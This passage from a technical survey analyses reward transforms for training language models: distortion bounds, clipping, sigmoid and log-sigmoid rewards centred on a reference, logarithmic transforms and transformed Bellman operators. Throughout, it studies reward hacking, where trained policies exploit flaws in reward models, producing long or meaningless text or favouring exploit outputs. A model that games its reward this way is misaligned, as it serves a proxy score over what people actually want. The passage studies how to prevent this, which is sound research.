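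Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss in a model where each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers response x to response y with probability σ(s × (utility of x − utility of y)). At s = 0 every choice is a coin flip, and at large s users nearly always choose the response they like better. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any policy within the KL limit could achieve to the average utility of the policy that the method produces, so a distortion of 1 is perfect. Their results hold for a single prompt and unlimited data, and they show that a KL limit and a KL penalty are interchangeable in this setting.

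Some distortion is unavoidable. Let s = 5, and suppose 2.5% of users give response A a utility of 1 and everything else 0. The other users give A a utility of 0 and everything else 0.01. A then wins half of its comparisons against every other response, because the small group's strong preference exactly offsets the large group's weak one. Its average utility is about 0.025, though, while the others average less than 0.01. With one comparison per user, no method can find A except by luck. Gölz and colleagues prove that when there are many possible responses, the distortion of any such method is at least

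(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)),

which is about 2.5 at s = 5 and close to s/2 for larger s. Nash learning achieves exactly this bound. It fits no reward at all, and looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in head-to-head comparisons.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, the rewards fitted in RLHF rank responses by what voting theorists call the Borda rule, which is how often each response wins against one drawn at random from the comparison data. The ranking therefore depends on which responses the developers chose to compare.

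Gölz and colleagues give an example with three responses and s = 10. Nearly all users give C a utility of 1, A a utility of 0.1 and B a utility of 0. The remaining 0.03% give B a utility of 1 and the others 0. C is about 22,000 times as common as A or B in the comparison data, so the rewards for A and B depend almost entirely on their comparisons with C. Both nearly always lose, but B's few supporters give it slightly more wins, so it gets the higher reward. If the base policy splits its outputs between A and B and almost never produces C, a KL limit can let training shift the policy between A and B but not to C. RLHF then selects B, whose average utility is 0.0003, instead of A, whose average utility is 0.1. In examples of this kind, the distortion grows at least exponentially with s.

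*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of RLHF that clips the fitted rewards before training the policy. It attributes the exponential loss to a mismatch between the distribution of responses in the comparison data and the distribution the base policy produces. Let D be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. In a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion grows in proportion to s × D, up to logarithmic factors. If the two distributions are the same, it grows only in proportion to s.

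*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the conditions for the matched case. Both responses in each comparison must come independently from the base policy, s must be at least 1, and the reward model must have unlimited comparisons. The bound has the same order as the best possible one but not the same constant.

| Method | Conditions | Worst-case distortion |
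|---|---|---|
| Any method | One comparison per user, many responses | At least about s/2 |
| Nash learning | Any base policy and comparison data | About s/2 |
| RLHF, no clip | No KL limit | Between about s and a multiple of s² |
| RLHF, no clip | KL limit, mismatched comparisons | At least exponential in s |
| RLHF with clip | KL penalty, matched comparisons | A multiple of s |
| RLHF with clip | KL penalty, mismatch up to D | About a multiple of s × D |

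The improvement in the last two rows can't all be credited to clipping. Gölz and colleagues obtain their exponential result for unclipped rewards with mismatched comparisons, and they leave the matched case open. The favourable matched result therefore differs from theirs in both clipping and matching.

The three-response example shows how a clip can help. A and B both have fitted rewards about 8 points below C's, and B's is only 0.15 higher than A's. A lower limit 5 points below C's reward gives A and B the same reward, so training does not shift the base policy's even split between them. Average utility then stays at about 0.05, half the maximum. Without the clip, it falls below 1/300 of the maximum. A limit 10 points below C's reward would change nothing. A clip can stop the difference between A and B from affecting training, but it cannot correct the ranking by putting A above B.

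These are worst cases, and measured distortions can be much smaller. Brodkey and colleagues simulated choices from people's ratings of four coffees, with s infinite, so that the worst-case formula gives no guarantee. They trained one policy for everybody by Nash learning and measured its distortion separately for groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.28, and fell to 1.08 with a policy that could give different groups different coffees. The experiment had only four options and no language-model training, so it is far from RLHF in practice, but it suggests that ordinary disagreement causes much less distortion than the constructed examples do.

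## Sigmoid and log-sigmoid transforms

The effect of a fixed clip depends on the arbitrary zero point of a reward model's scores, and the clip creates a sharp corner in the reward at a point the developer has to guess. Smooth transforms avoid both problems. They subtract the score of a reference output for the same prompt, a step called centring, and pass the difference through a curve that flattens as scores rise. The two main versions are ln σ(U − U_ref) and σ(U − U_ref), where U is the output's score and U_ref is the reference's.

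### Deriving the log-sigmoid

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, obtain the first version by asking what training is supposed to produce. They count an output as good if people would prefer it to the reference, and they want a model that behaves like the base policy restricted to its good outputs. By Bayes' rule, that model gives output y a probability proportional to

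π0(y) × P(y is good).

To allow for stronger or weaker optimisation, they raise the second factor to the power 1/β. The tilted policy for a reward u is proportional to π0(y) exp(u(y)/β), so the two match if u(y) = ln P(y is good). The preference formula behind RLHF supplies that probability, σ(U − U_ref), and the reward becomes

u = ln σ(U − U_ref).

If a reward model scores every response to one prompt 3 points too high, U and U_ref both rise by 3 and u stays the same.

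| U − U_ref | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10.00 | 0.00005 |
| −2 | −2.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.88 |
| 10 | −0.00005 | 0.99995 |

Well below the reference, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line, so training uses nearly the raw score. Above the reference, it flattens towards zero. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues give the example of two responses that would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. On raw scores at β = 1, tilting multiplies the odds of the second against the first by about 10, although a reader would hardly notice the difference and a learned reward model probably can't detect it reliably. After the transform, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Stronger optimisation widens the gap, and at β = 0.1 the factors are about 10 billion and 1.1.

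The log-sigmoid has a maximum of zero but no minimum, so its range R is infinite and the growth cap exp(R/β) does not apply. A one-sided cap still limits how much more likely any output can become. At β = 1, the tilted policy is exactly the base policy conditioned on beating the reference, so no output can become more than 1/p times as likely, where p is the base policy's average chance of doing so. For β below 1, the limit is (1/p)^(1/β). With p = 0.2, that is 25 at β = 0.5 and almost 10 million at β = 0.1.

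The log-sigmoid's lack of a minimum is useful when developers combine several rewards. The sum of two log-sigmoids is the logarithm of the probability that an output is good in both respects, provided the two judgements are independent for any given output. Suppose one response beats the helpfulness reference 90% of the time and the harmlessness reference 90% of the time, while another beats them 45% and 99% of the time. The raw scores add up to the same total, so training on their sum would not favour either response. The log-sigmoid sum favours the balanced response, whose probability of being good in both respects is 0.81 rather than 0.45, because a very high score on one property cannot make up for a failure on the other.

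Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, tested whether the low or high end of such a curve matters more. They doubled harmlessness scores below a threshold, compressed those above it, and added an unchanged helpfulness score. An automated judge preferred the resulting 2-billion-parameter model on harmlessness in 75% of comparisons, excluding ties. Removing the compression changed the results only modestly, but removing the doubling severely reduced helpfulness because the model began to dodge questions. Most of the effect in that experiment came from the treatment of low scores, and a bound on high scores would not have reproduced it.

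Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested their transform on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with a 220-million-parameter reward model and proximal policy optimization (PPO). They trained models at many values of β and compared them at equal KL divergence from the base policy. The transformed reward gave better results at every divergence, as judged by both a larger reward model and a separate language model. It also reduced two shortcuts that the raw reward had encouraged, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. At equal divergence, the model trained on the transformed reward produced fewer outputs with very high scores and fewer with very low ones. The drop in very low scores suggests that part of the gain came from using more of the divergence on prompts where the model was doing badly, which has little to do with extreme errors.

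### Centring without the curve, and the curve without centring

In the same experiments, neither half of the transform helped by itself. Centring alone did not change performance, as theory predicts, because shifting the reward by a constant leaves the tilted policy unchanged.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, nevertheless report gains from centring alone. They trained Llama 7B with PPO, subtracting from each reward the average score of several responses generated by the starting model. On harmlessness prompts, their model won 32% of comparisons against ordinary PPO, lost 15% and tied the rest. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and human annotators settled the ones where it was inconsistent or declared a tie. Both findings can be right, because real training runs stop before the optimum, and centring can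 make training smoother without changing the optimum.

The log-sigmoid without centring, which uses zero as the reference for every prompt, did worse than the raw reward. On prompts where scores are high, nearly every output falls on the flat part of the curve, so the transformed rewards barely differ and give little training signal. Where scores are low, the curve is nearly straight, so the transform has little effect. A fixed clip has the same weakness, so some of the success of smooth transforms comes from the reference rather than the smoothness.

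### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, which they revised in 2026, drop the logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward, uses

σ(U − U_ref),

which is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the output to the reference. Both guarantees for bounded rewards apply, with R = 1. The references are responses from the starting model, a version of the base model that has already learned from examples of good answers. By default the method averages the sigmoid over ten of them, though one worked about as well.

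Fu and colleagues recommend a bounded reward that rises quickly and then levels off. Centring the sigmoid on the reference reward provides the quick rise, because the policy begins as a copy of the model that wrote the references and so starts where the curve is steepest. In their tests, centred curves performed better than uncentred ones. A curve shifted to the right, so that it rose slowly and then abruptly, gave low win rates early in training and reward hacking later.

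For the main comparison, they trained Gemma2-2B, an open 2-billion-parameter model, with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 prompts, using a KL coefficient β of 0.005 for every method. Their reward model picked the better of two responses about 70% of the time. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then compared each trained model with the starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, with a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. The table also gives scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations.

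| Training reward | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Sigmoid of centred score | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Log-sigmoid of centred score | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Score minus running mean, divided by running standard deviation | 0.0% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
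| Clip to running mean ± one standard deviation | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Reward model with a penalty on large scores | 0.0% | 1,868 | 1.45 |
| Reward model with length separated out | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |

Where the win rate was near zero, the text had become useless. For example, when a user asked for slides on chip design in aerospace and defence, a model trained on raw scores answered with a meaningless string of technical and aerospace words.

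The log-sigmoid's result is less bad than it looks, because it beat the starting model 53.8% of the time before the length correction and also had a higher MT-Bench score. The shared β probably also hurt its result, since Wang, Nagpal and colleagues had used values 4 to 28 times as large for helpfulness (about 0.02 to 0.14). The log-sigmoid differs little from the sigmoid above the reference, so the difference in this test could come from the low end, where the log-sigmoid still gives large negative rewards.

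Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the span between the lowest and highest. If the span is fixed, this has the same effect as multiplying β by the span. For example, if the scores spanned 20 points, min-max scaling at β = 0.005 would be equivalent to using the raw score at β = 0.1. Fu and colleagues separately found that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 on raw scores lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. Min-max scaling, the second-best method in the table, may therefore have succeeded mostly by strengthening the KL penalty. The table doesn't include the raw score with a well-chosen β.

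### Why a moving band failed and a fixed ceiling helped

The clip in the table did no better than the raw score, but reward hacking decreased when Fu and colleagues replaced the score with min(U, 5) in the same study. Lowering that ceiling helped in the same way as raising the KL coefficient. They don't explain why one clip worked and the other didn't. The most likely reason, inferred from how the two rules work, is that the first clip computes its limits from recent scores, so they move up with the policy. As the policy finds higher-scoring outputs, the running mean and the upper limit rise, so there is always more reward just above the current average and the reward has no fixed bound over a whole run.

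The three-output example shows how fast this can happen. Under the base policy, the average score is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 3.21, so the first upper limit is 3.5. At β = 1, the tilted policy under that limit produces 44% good outputs and 2% exploits, a large improvement. Those 2% raise the average score to 2.9 and the standard deviation to 13.9, so a band recomputed from the new policy's outputs has an upper limit of 16.8. With that limit, exploits make up 99.99% of the optimal policy's outputs, whereas a limit fixed at 3.5 would have kept them at 2%. The next band would run from about 99 to 101, so good and ordinary outputs would both receive the lowest reward.

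Real running averages change more gradually than this, and they may include old scores that slow the band's movement. Other explanations are possible. A moving band gives the same output different rewards at different times, which makes rewards harder to predict during training. Min-max scaling also uses running statistics, but a new highest score still earns the maximum reward of 1 and lowers the rewards for the other scores.

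That downward push causes a problem when the highest score is an outlier. Wang, Lin and colleagues, whose threshold rule is described under clipping, found that min-max scaling worked inconsistently when they used shaped rewards to steer a model's choice of words without retraining it. They suggest this is because one extreme value squeezes all the other rewards into a narrow range. In the three-output example, min-max scaling turns scores of 0, 2 and 100 into 0, 0.02 and 1, so the exploit's lead over the good output is still 49 times the good output's lead over the ordinary one.

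### What the gains are evidence for

Fu and colleagues credit their method's success mainly to a more stable critic. In PPO, the critic is a second network that predicts the reward an unfinished output will eventually earn, and the policy learns from the difference between the prediction and the outcome. Very large rewards make the critic's task harder, and bad predictions then move the policy in the wrong direction. The critic's error was smaller and more stable with the sigmoid than with raw scores.

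They support this with a theorem on the return, the sum of the rewards from a given token onwards, with each later token's reward discounted by a further factor of γ. If every token's reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². The theorem is correct, but its limit is too loose to be of much use for these runs. At their γ of 0.999 the limit is one million, whereas a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives once, at the end of the text, has a variance of at most 0.25 before counting the KL terms. After rescaling, the theorem also holds for any bounded reward, so it can't explain why some bounded rewards failed.

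Other results fit the critic explanation better. Fu and colleagues trained four base models on a dataset of helpfulness conversations with PPO and with A2C, a simpler algorithm that also uses a critic. In several runs with the raw reward, the proxy reward first rose while the win rate fell, as in ordinary reward hacking, and then the proxy reward itself collapsed. With Gemma2-2B and A2C, the raw proxy reward rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 and then dropped to about 1.7, and the win rate fell to 0.40. The sigmoid kept the win rate near 0.74. Reward hacking can explain a high proxy reward with low true value, but a fall in the proxy reward points to unstable training.

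The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic and already rescales scores within each group of outputs. With raw scores, Llama3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 while the proxy reward kept rising. With the sigmoid, the same divergence was milder and the win rate ended near 0.62. Since GRPO has no critic, this is some evidence that flattening high scores limits exploitation directly but doesn't prevent it. With Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores finished slightly ahead of the sigmoid under GRPO, at about 0.84 against 0.81, and training on raw scores didn't collapse under PPO.

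Fu and colleagues state that their method does little to improve the best checkpoint, the saved version of the model with the highest win rate during training. It mainly keeps the win rate high for longer, so developers can be less precise about when to stop training. The table above compares models at the end of one pass, when several of the runs had already collapsed, so it overstates the method's advantage over stopping the raw-reward run in time. In a second pass, win rates declined with min-max scaling and with averaged reward models but held up with the sigmoid. Human ratings of 200 examples gave win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, similar to the automated judge's 68.5%, although two of the study's authors did the rating.

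None of this is strong evidence about heavy tails. The closest evidence is on calibration, where the reward model's estimated preference tracked the judge's win rate up to about 0.8 and became unreliable above that. A preference of 0.8 corresponds to a score only 1.4 points above the reference, so the scores became unreliable well before they were extreme. Beyond that point, a policy can gain at most 0.2 more reward under the sigmoid, whereas the raw score has no such limit.

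Even that small remainder is large compared with β. At β = 0.005, an extra reward of 0.2 multiplies an output's odds by e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, and the cap on growth for the whole range, exp(R/β), is e²⁰⁰, which is too large to exclude anything. The limit that boundedness places on the tilted policy therefore did not keep these models sensible. The most likely explanations are steadier learning and a run too short to approach the optimum.

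### Choosing the reference

Developers must still decide how good the reference should be. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, estimated from 64 samples. For harmlessness, they used variations on a refusal to answer. Fu and colleagues used ordinary responses from the starting model.

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, compared references of different quality. Their reward model reads an output and a reference together and estimates the probability that the output is better. They run it with the two texts in both orders and average the estimates, so that an output identical to its reference gets exactly 0.5. On a 70-billion-parameter model at ByteDance, with β = 0.001, their method raised the overall score on an internal test from 50.9 to 52.3 compared with ordinary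 PPO. The gain can't be credited to the bounded reward alone, because the reward model changed too. Results on public benchmarks were mixed, higher on instruction following and lower on coding.

Xu and colleagues varied only the reference in a smaller model. The overall score was 39.2 with a single random response as the reference, 40.7 with the best of 5 and 41.7 with the best of 30, but only 41.2 with the best of 50. A strong reference leaves the policy room to improve. They attribute the drop at 50 to the reward model that picked the references, because its highest scores become less trustworthy as the number of candidates grows. Best-of-n selection can therefore put a response that exploits the reward model into the training target.

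The sigmoid and the log-sigmoid behave differently when the reference is too high. Below the reference the sigmoid curves upwards, so it enlarges differences between higher scores relative to those between lower scores. The log-sigmoid never does this. For the three-output example, the table shows the ratio of the exploit's lead over the good output to the good output's lead over the ordinary one. On raw scores this ratio is 49.

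| Score of the reference | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 3,400 | 4.0 |

With the reference at 10, the sigmoid gives ordinary and good outputs almost the same reward, close to zero, and only an exploit gets a substantial reward. Although bounded, this reward is far worse than the raw score. The same problem may explain why the right-shifted curve led to hacking in Fu and colleagues' tests. A reference at 100 would be worse still. Best-of-n selection produces one whenever an exploit is among the candidates, which happens on about 3% of prompts in the example with 30 candidates and about 5% with 50.

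Wang, Lin and colleagues instead calculate the reference, a prompt-specific threshold, and centre a sigmoid of height B on it. A step function is optimal in their theory, but it flips the reward on tiny differences in score and gives many different responses the same reward, so they use the smooth curve. On one dataset with Qwen3-8B and a method called controlled decoding, the average score was 3.10 with raw rewards, 2.96 with a hard cap, 3.18 with a sigmoid centred on the sample mean and 3.37 with their threshold. The hard cap did worse than no cap because it erased differences among responses that were all fairly good. The scores come from the same reward model that steered the decoding, so by themselves they are evidence of better optimisation of the proxy reward U, not of the true value V. However, in the same setting, GPT-4 rated responses from the threshold method as good as or better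 than those from raw rewards in 64% of comparisons.

### A strict transform delays the exploit

Even with a well-placed reference, an exploit that scores above every good output still scores above them after either transform, because the sigmoid and log-sigmoid are both strictly increasing. However small that lead is, a small enough β makes the exploit dominate.

With the reference at 0, the tilted policies in the three-output example are as follows.

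| β | Good outputs, sigmoid | Exploits, sigmoid | Average V, sigmoid | Average V, log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 0.2% | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 81.0% | 2.7% | 1.62 | 1.87 |
| 0.05 | 89.8% | 9.8% | 1.80 | 1.77 |
| 0.02 | 20.3% | 79.7% | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For β between about 0.05 and 0.1 the transform works very well. Average true value reaches 1.84 at best with the sigmoid and 1.89 with the log-sigmoid, whereas no value of β lifts it above about 0.21 on raw scores. Then it collapses. Exploits overtake good outputs when β falls below

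d / ln(q/p),

where d is the exploit's lead in transformed reward, and q and p are the base probabilities of good outputs and exploits. Since q/p is 99, the logarithm is 4.6. The raw lead of 98 points puts the crossover at β ≈ 21, and the sigmoid's lead of 0.12 puts it at 0.026. The log-sigmoid's is almost the same, at 0.028.

Clipping rewards at 2, the best limit for this example, makes d zero, so there is no crossover and average true value approaches 1.98 as β shrinks. But the limit has to be in exactly the right place. With a limit of 5, a good output's reward is 3 points below an exploit's, the crossover returns at β ≈ 0.65, and average true value never exceeds about 0.92. The sigmoid performs slightly worse than the ideal clip but is much less sensitive to where the good scores end.

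A strict transform behaves almost like a clip for outputs far above the reference. If a good output scores 12 points above the reference, the sigmoid gives an exploit only about 0.000006 more reward, and the crossover falls to a β of roughly one in a million. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of 20 rounds to exactly 1, so a good output 20 points above the reference gets the same reward as an exploit. Strictness matters when good outputs are only a few points above the reference, as in the example. The β of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used is about five times below the crossover there, and a policy trained to its optimum would produce exploits almost exclusively.

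## Logarithmic transforms

A plain logarithm keeps rising at high scores, though more and more slowly, whereas the log-sigmoid flattens towards zero. A rise from 100 to 1,000 adds as much to ln U as a rise from 10 to 100. A logarithm therefore thins a heavy tail without bounding it, and how much it protects depends on how heavy the original tail was.

### What a logarithm does to a tail

For a positive reward, ln U exceeds s exactly when U exceeds e^s, so

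P(ln U > s) = P(U > e^s).

A Pareto reward U has P(U > t) = 1/t^α for t ≥ 1, where α is the tail exponent and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Its logarithm has P(ln U > s) = e^(−αs), an exponential distribution with rate α, which is at the boundary between light and heavy tails.

| Raw reward | Tail of U | Tail of ln U | β at which training on ln U has an optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, θ = 1/4 | e^(−t^(1/4)) | e^(−e^(s/4)) | Any |
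| Lognormal | Heavier than Weibull, lighter than Pareto | Normal | Any |
| Pareto | 1/t^α | e^(−αs) | Above 1/α |
| Log-Pareto | 1/(ln t)² | 1/s², still heavy | None |

The Weibull row matches the stress test by Zhang and colleagues, who raised a reward model's scores to high powers. They show that raising a roughly normal score to the 8th power gives it a tail that falls about as slowly as the Weibull tail. A logarithm almost reverses this, because ln(r⁸) = 8 ln r for positive r. Training on ln(r⁸) is therefore the same as training on ln r with β divided by 8.

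The log-Pareto reward stays heavy-tailed after a logarithm, but its average is infinite before the transform. If U is positive and has a finite average m, Markov's inequality gives P(U > e^s) ≤ m·e^(−s), so ln U is always light-tailed. For such a reward, one logarithm is therefore enough to make the theorem by Kwa and colleagues, in which the average reward grows without limit while the KL divergence goes to zero, no longer apply.

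In the earlier Pareto example, where α = 2, giving 0.1% of outputs scores above 10,000 raises the average of ln U by only 0.0092, with a divergence of 0.0105 nats. No policy with that divergence can raise the average by more than about 0.076. Giving 0.001% of outputs scores above 100 million raises it by 0.00018, with a divergence of 0.00024 nats. The gain in ln U shrinks along with the divergence, whereas the gain in U grew. At β = 1, the penalty exceeds the gain in ln U for both changes.

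### The condition on β

With ln U as the reward, the tilting factor exp(ln U/β) is simply U^(1/β). The tilted policy is

π*(y) = π0(y) × U(y)^(1/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of U^(1/β) under the base policy. For a Pareto reward this average equals α/(α − 1/β) when 1/β is less than α, and it is infinite otherwise. An optimum therefore exists only if

β > 1/α.

If α = 3, β must exceed one third. The tilted policy's scores then follow another Pareto distribution, with a smaller exponent of 3 − 1/β.

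| β | Tail exponent of U | Average of ln U | Outputs scoring above 100 | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 3 | 0.33 | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 3.2 |
| 0.35 | 0.14 | 7 | 52% | 17 |
| 1/3 or less | No optimum | | | |

To see why the optimum disappears, consider a policy that behaves like the base policy restricted to scores above t. Its average ln U is ln t + 1/α, and its KL divergence is α ln t. The training objective is then

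1/α + (1 − αβ) ln t,

which grows without limit as t rises if β is below 1/α. (At exactly 1/α other policies have the same effect, more slowly.) The divergence grows as well, so strong optimisation no longer gets its gains for almost nothing, but it still has no finite answer.

The theorem that harder optimisation helps when the error is light-tailed assumes that an optimal policy exists for every small β. That assumption fails here, so the theorem can't apply, even though ln U is light-tailed.

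The condition that β exceed 1/α is hard to meet in practice. At the β of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used in their sigmoid experiments, a Pareto reward would need a tail exponent above 200. Real rewards have a maximum, so an optimum always exists, but when β is below 1/α the policy concentrates near that maximum. With α = 3 and β = 0.2, about 99% of its outputs score within a factor of ten of the maximum, however large the maximum is. If the error is independent of V and has a much heavier tail than V, those outputs are on average no better than the base policy's. Taking the logarithm twice would remove the condition on β, but it would also shrink the differences among ordinary scores.

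### Where zero lies

Multiplying every score by ten adds the same constant to every ln U and leaves the tilted policy unchanged, but adding a constant to every score changes the policy. A logarithm therefore suits quantities with a true zero and an arbitrary unit, such as money, but not a reward model's scores, whose zero is arbitrary.

In the three-output example, some scores are 0, so we use ln(1 + U). Average true value then peaks at 0.49, at β ≈ 0.82, where the policy produces 24% good outputs and 18% exploits. That peak is higher than the 0.21 from raw scores but far below the 1.84 from a centred sigmoid. Lowering β to 0.5 raises exploits to 85% of outputs. Adding 3 to every score before the transform lowers the peak to 0.30.

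Without the added 1, a score of zero has a logarithm of minus infinity. This problem arises in GFlowNets, a family of training methods that teach a model to produce each output with probability proportional to a reward. *SkillFlow* (2026) proves that GFlowNets have the same optimum as maximising the average log reward plus a bonus for randomness.

*PosteriorBench* (2026) uses this kind of training to make a language model sample from its own outputs restricted to those that show a chosen behaviour. Outputs without the behaviour should get zero reward, but because the training loss takes the logarithm of every reward, they get a floor of 10⁻⁸ times their base probability. Each behaviour occurs in at least one base output in 100,000, so an ideally trained sampler would show it more than 99.9% of the time. With a floor of 10⁻³, it could show the behaviour as little as 1% of the time. The floor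 also sets the gap in log reward between success and failure, here ln 10⁸ ≈ 18.4 points, and so determines how strongly training can favour success.

### Averages of logarithms

Maximising the average of ln U is a different goal from maximising the average of U. Suppose one policy always scores 2, and another scores M with probability 1% and 1 otherwise. Their average scores are equal when M = 101, but their average logarithms are equal only when M = 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Training on the logarithm therefore heavily discounts rare high scores, which helps if those scores come from exploits but hurts if they come from discoveries.

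Near zero, a logarithm magnifies the penalty for rare failures. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes an agent whose reward is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct action out of four, minus the natural logarithm of 1/4. The reward can't exceed 1.39, but a probability of 0.001 earns about −5.5. The designers would have to give this term a very small weight to keep such penalties from outweighing the task reward and making the agent too cautious.

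*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares probability and log-probability as rewards for training language models. The models write out their reasoning and are rewarded according to how probable that reasoning makes a known reference answer. Using the probability itself maximises the expected rate of exact matches, while using its logarithm resembles the loss from a model's initial training on text.

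On mathematics problems with short, checkable answers, both rewards slightly outperformed ordinary pass-or-fail rewards. On long answers, the models learned nothing from the probability reward, because the chance of matching a whole passage exactly is close to zero. The log-probability reward still worked there, about as well as supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the reference answers.

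However, the logarithm also shortened the models' reasoning at first, and the reasoning stayed very short on long answers. One possible reason is that the logarithm penalises rare failures heavily. Suppose reasoning gives the reference answer a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.000001 the other half, while answering directly always gives it 0.01. Reasoning then has the higher average probability (0.45 against 0.01) but the lower average logarithm (−7.0 against −4.6).

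### Tasks with many steps

So far each output has earned one reward, at the end. An agent that plays a game or operates a computer may earn a reward at every step. The transform must then apply to the whole return, the total of the rewards still to come, because the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms. Suppose one strategy earns 100 points in a single step and another earns 5 points in each of ten steps. The first has twice the total, but adding up ln(1 + reward) step by step gives 4.6 for the first and 17.9 for the second. An agent trained on that sum would learn to collect many small rewards, even when their total is lower.

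Value-learning methods make this awkward because they never handle the whole return at once. They estimate Q(x, a), the average return after action a in state x, from the Bellman equation

Q(x, a) = average of [r + γ max Q(x′, a′)],

where r is the immediate reward, x′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next action a′, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. The right-hand side adds a reward to an existing estimate, so replacing both by their logarithms would give the wrong total.

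Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, solved this with a transformed Bellman operator. For a strictly increasing function h with inverse h⁻¹, the transformed value obeys

Q(x, a) = average of h(r + γ max h⁻¹(Q(x′, a′))).

At each update the method converts the next state's estimate back to the raw scale, adds the raw reward, and compresses the total. Their h is not a logarithm but a signed square root with a small linear term,

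h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z.

It turns 100 into about 10 and 10,000 into about 199. The linear term prevents the inverse from becoming too steep.

Pohlen and colleagues used the transformed operator to keep learning stable, because Atari games award points on very different scales and large, variable targets can make value learning diverge. With the operator in place of the conventional clip, they trained on raw rewards and exceeded the average human score on 40 of 42 games with a single set of hyperparameters. Human demonstrations and another stabilising term also contributed to this result. When the researchers removed only the transform in tests on six games, learning stayed stable but performance was significantly worse.

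The transform does not change the optimal policy in a deterministic environment, but it can in a random one because the operator averages after compressing. For example, a 10% chance of 50 points is worth 5 on average, more than a guaranteed 2 points. But h(2) = 0.75 and 0.1 × h(50) = 0.66, so the agent would take the 2 points. Their proof that repeated updates settle on a single answer in random environments also requires a discount factor below about 0.02, whereas they trained with 0.999.

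Applying h to a reward would not protect against heavy-tailed error either. The square root turns a Pareto tail with exponent α into one with exponent 2α, which is still heavy. For very large scores, the linear term restores the original exponent.

van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, used a true logarithm, c ln(x + γ^k) + d, where γ^k keeps the function defined at zero and c and d set its scale and offset. Negative rewards need a second value function. The logarithm evens out the gaps between the values of good and bad actions in different states, which helps an agent learn with a lower discount factor.

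They also removed the bias against gambles. Their update first moves the old estimate a small step towards the new sample on the raw scale, then takes logarithms. As the step size shrinks to zero, the estimates converge to the ordinary Q-values, so the optimal policy is unchanged even in random environments. But the correction also gives rare, enormous rewards their full weight again, so the agent has as much reason to pursue an exploit as one trained without the transform.

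### The symmetric logarithm in DreamerV3

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, use the signed logarithm under the name symlog, with an inverse called symexp:

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1), symexp(x) = sign(x) (e^|x| − 1).

Unlike an ordinary logarithm, symlog accepts negative numbers, and it hardly changes inputs near zero. The agent DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and trains on experience simulated by that model. It has to predict sensor readings, rewards and returns whose size varies widely between tasks. Squared errors on large raw targets can make training diverge, so its networks learn to predict the symlog of the target, and the inverse function, symexp, converts the prediction back. With one configuration, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks.

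Rewards and returns may be random, so averaging them on the logarithmic scale would produce the same bias as before. A network trained with squared error on symlog targets would value the 10% chance of 50 points at 0.48. DreamerV3 instead predicts a probability for each of a series of reference values, spaced exponentially between about −485 million and 485 million. It then averages the reference values themselves, weighted by these probabilities, which gives the correct value of 5.

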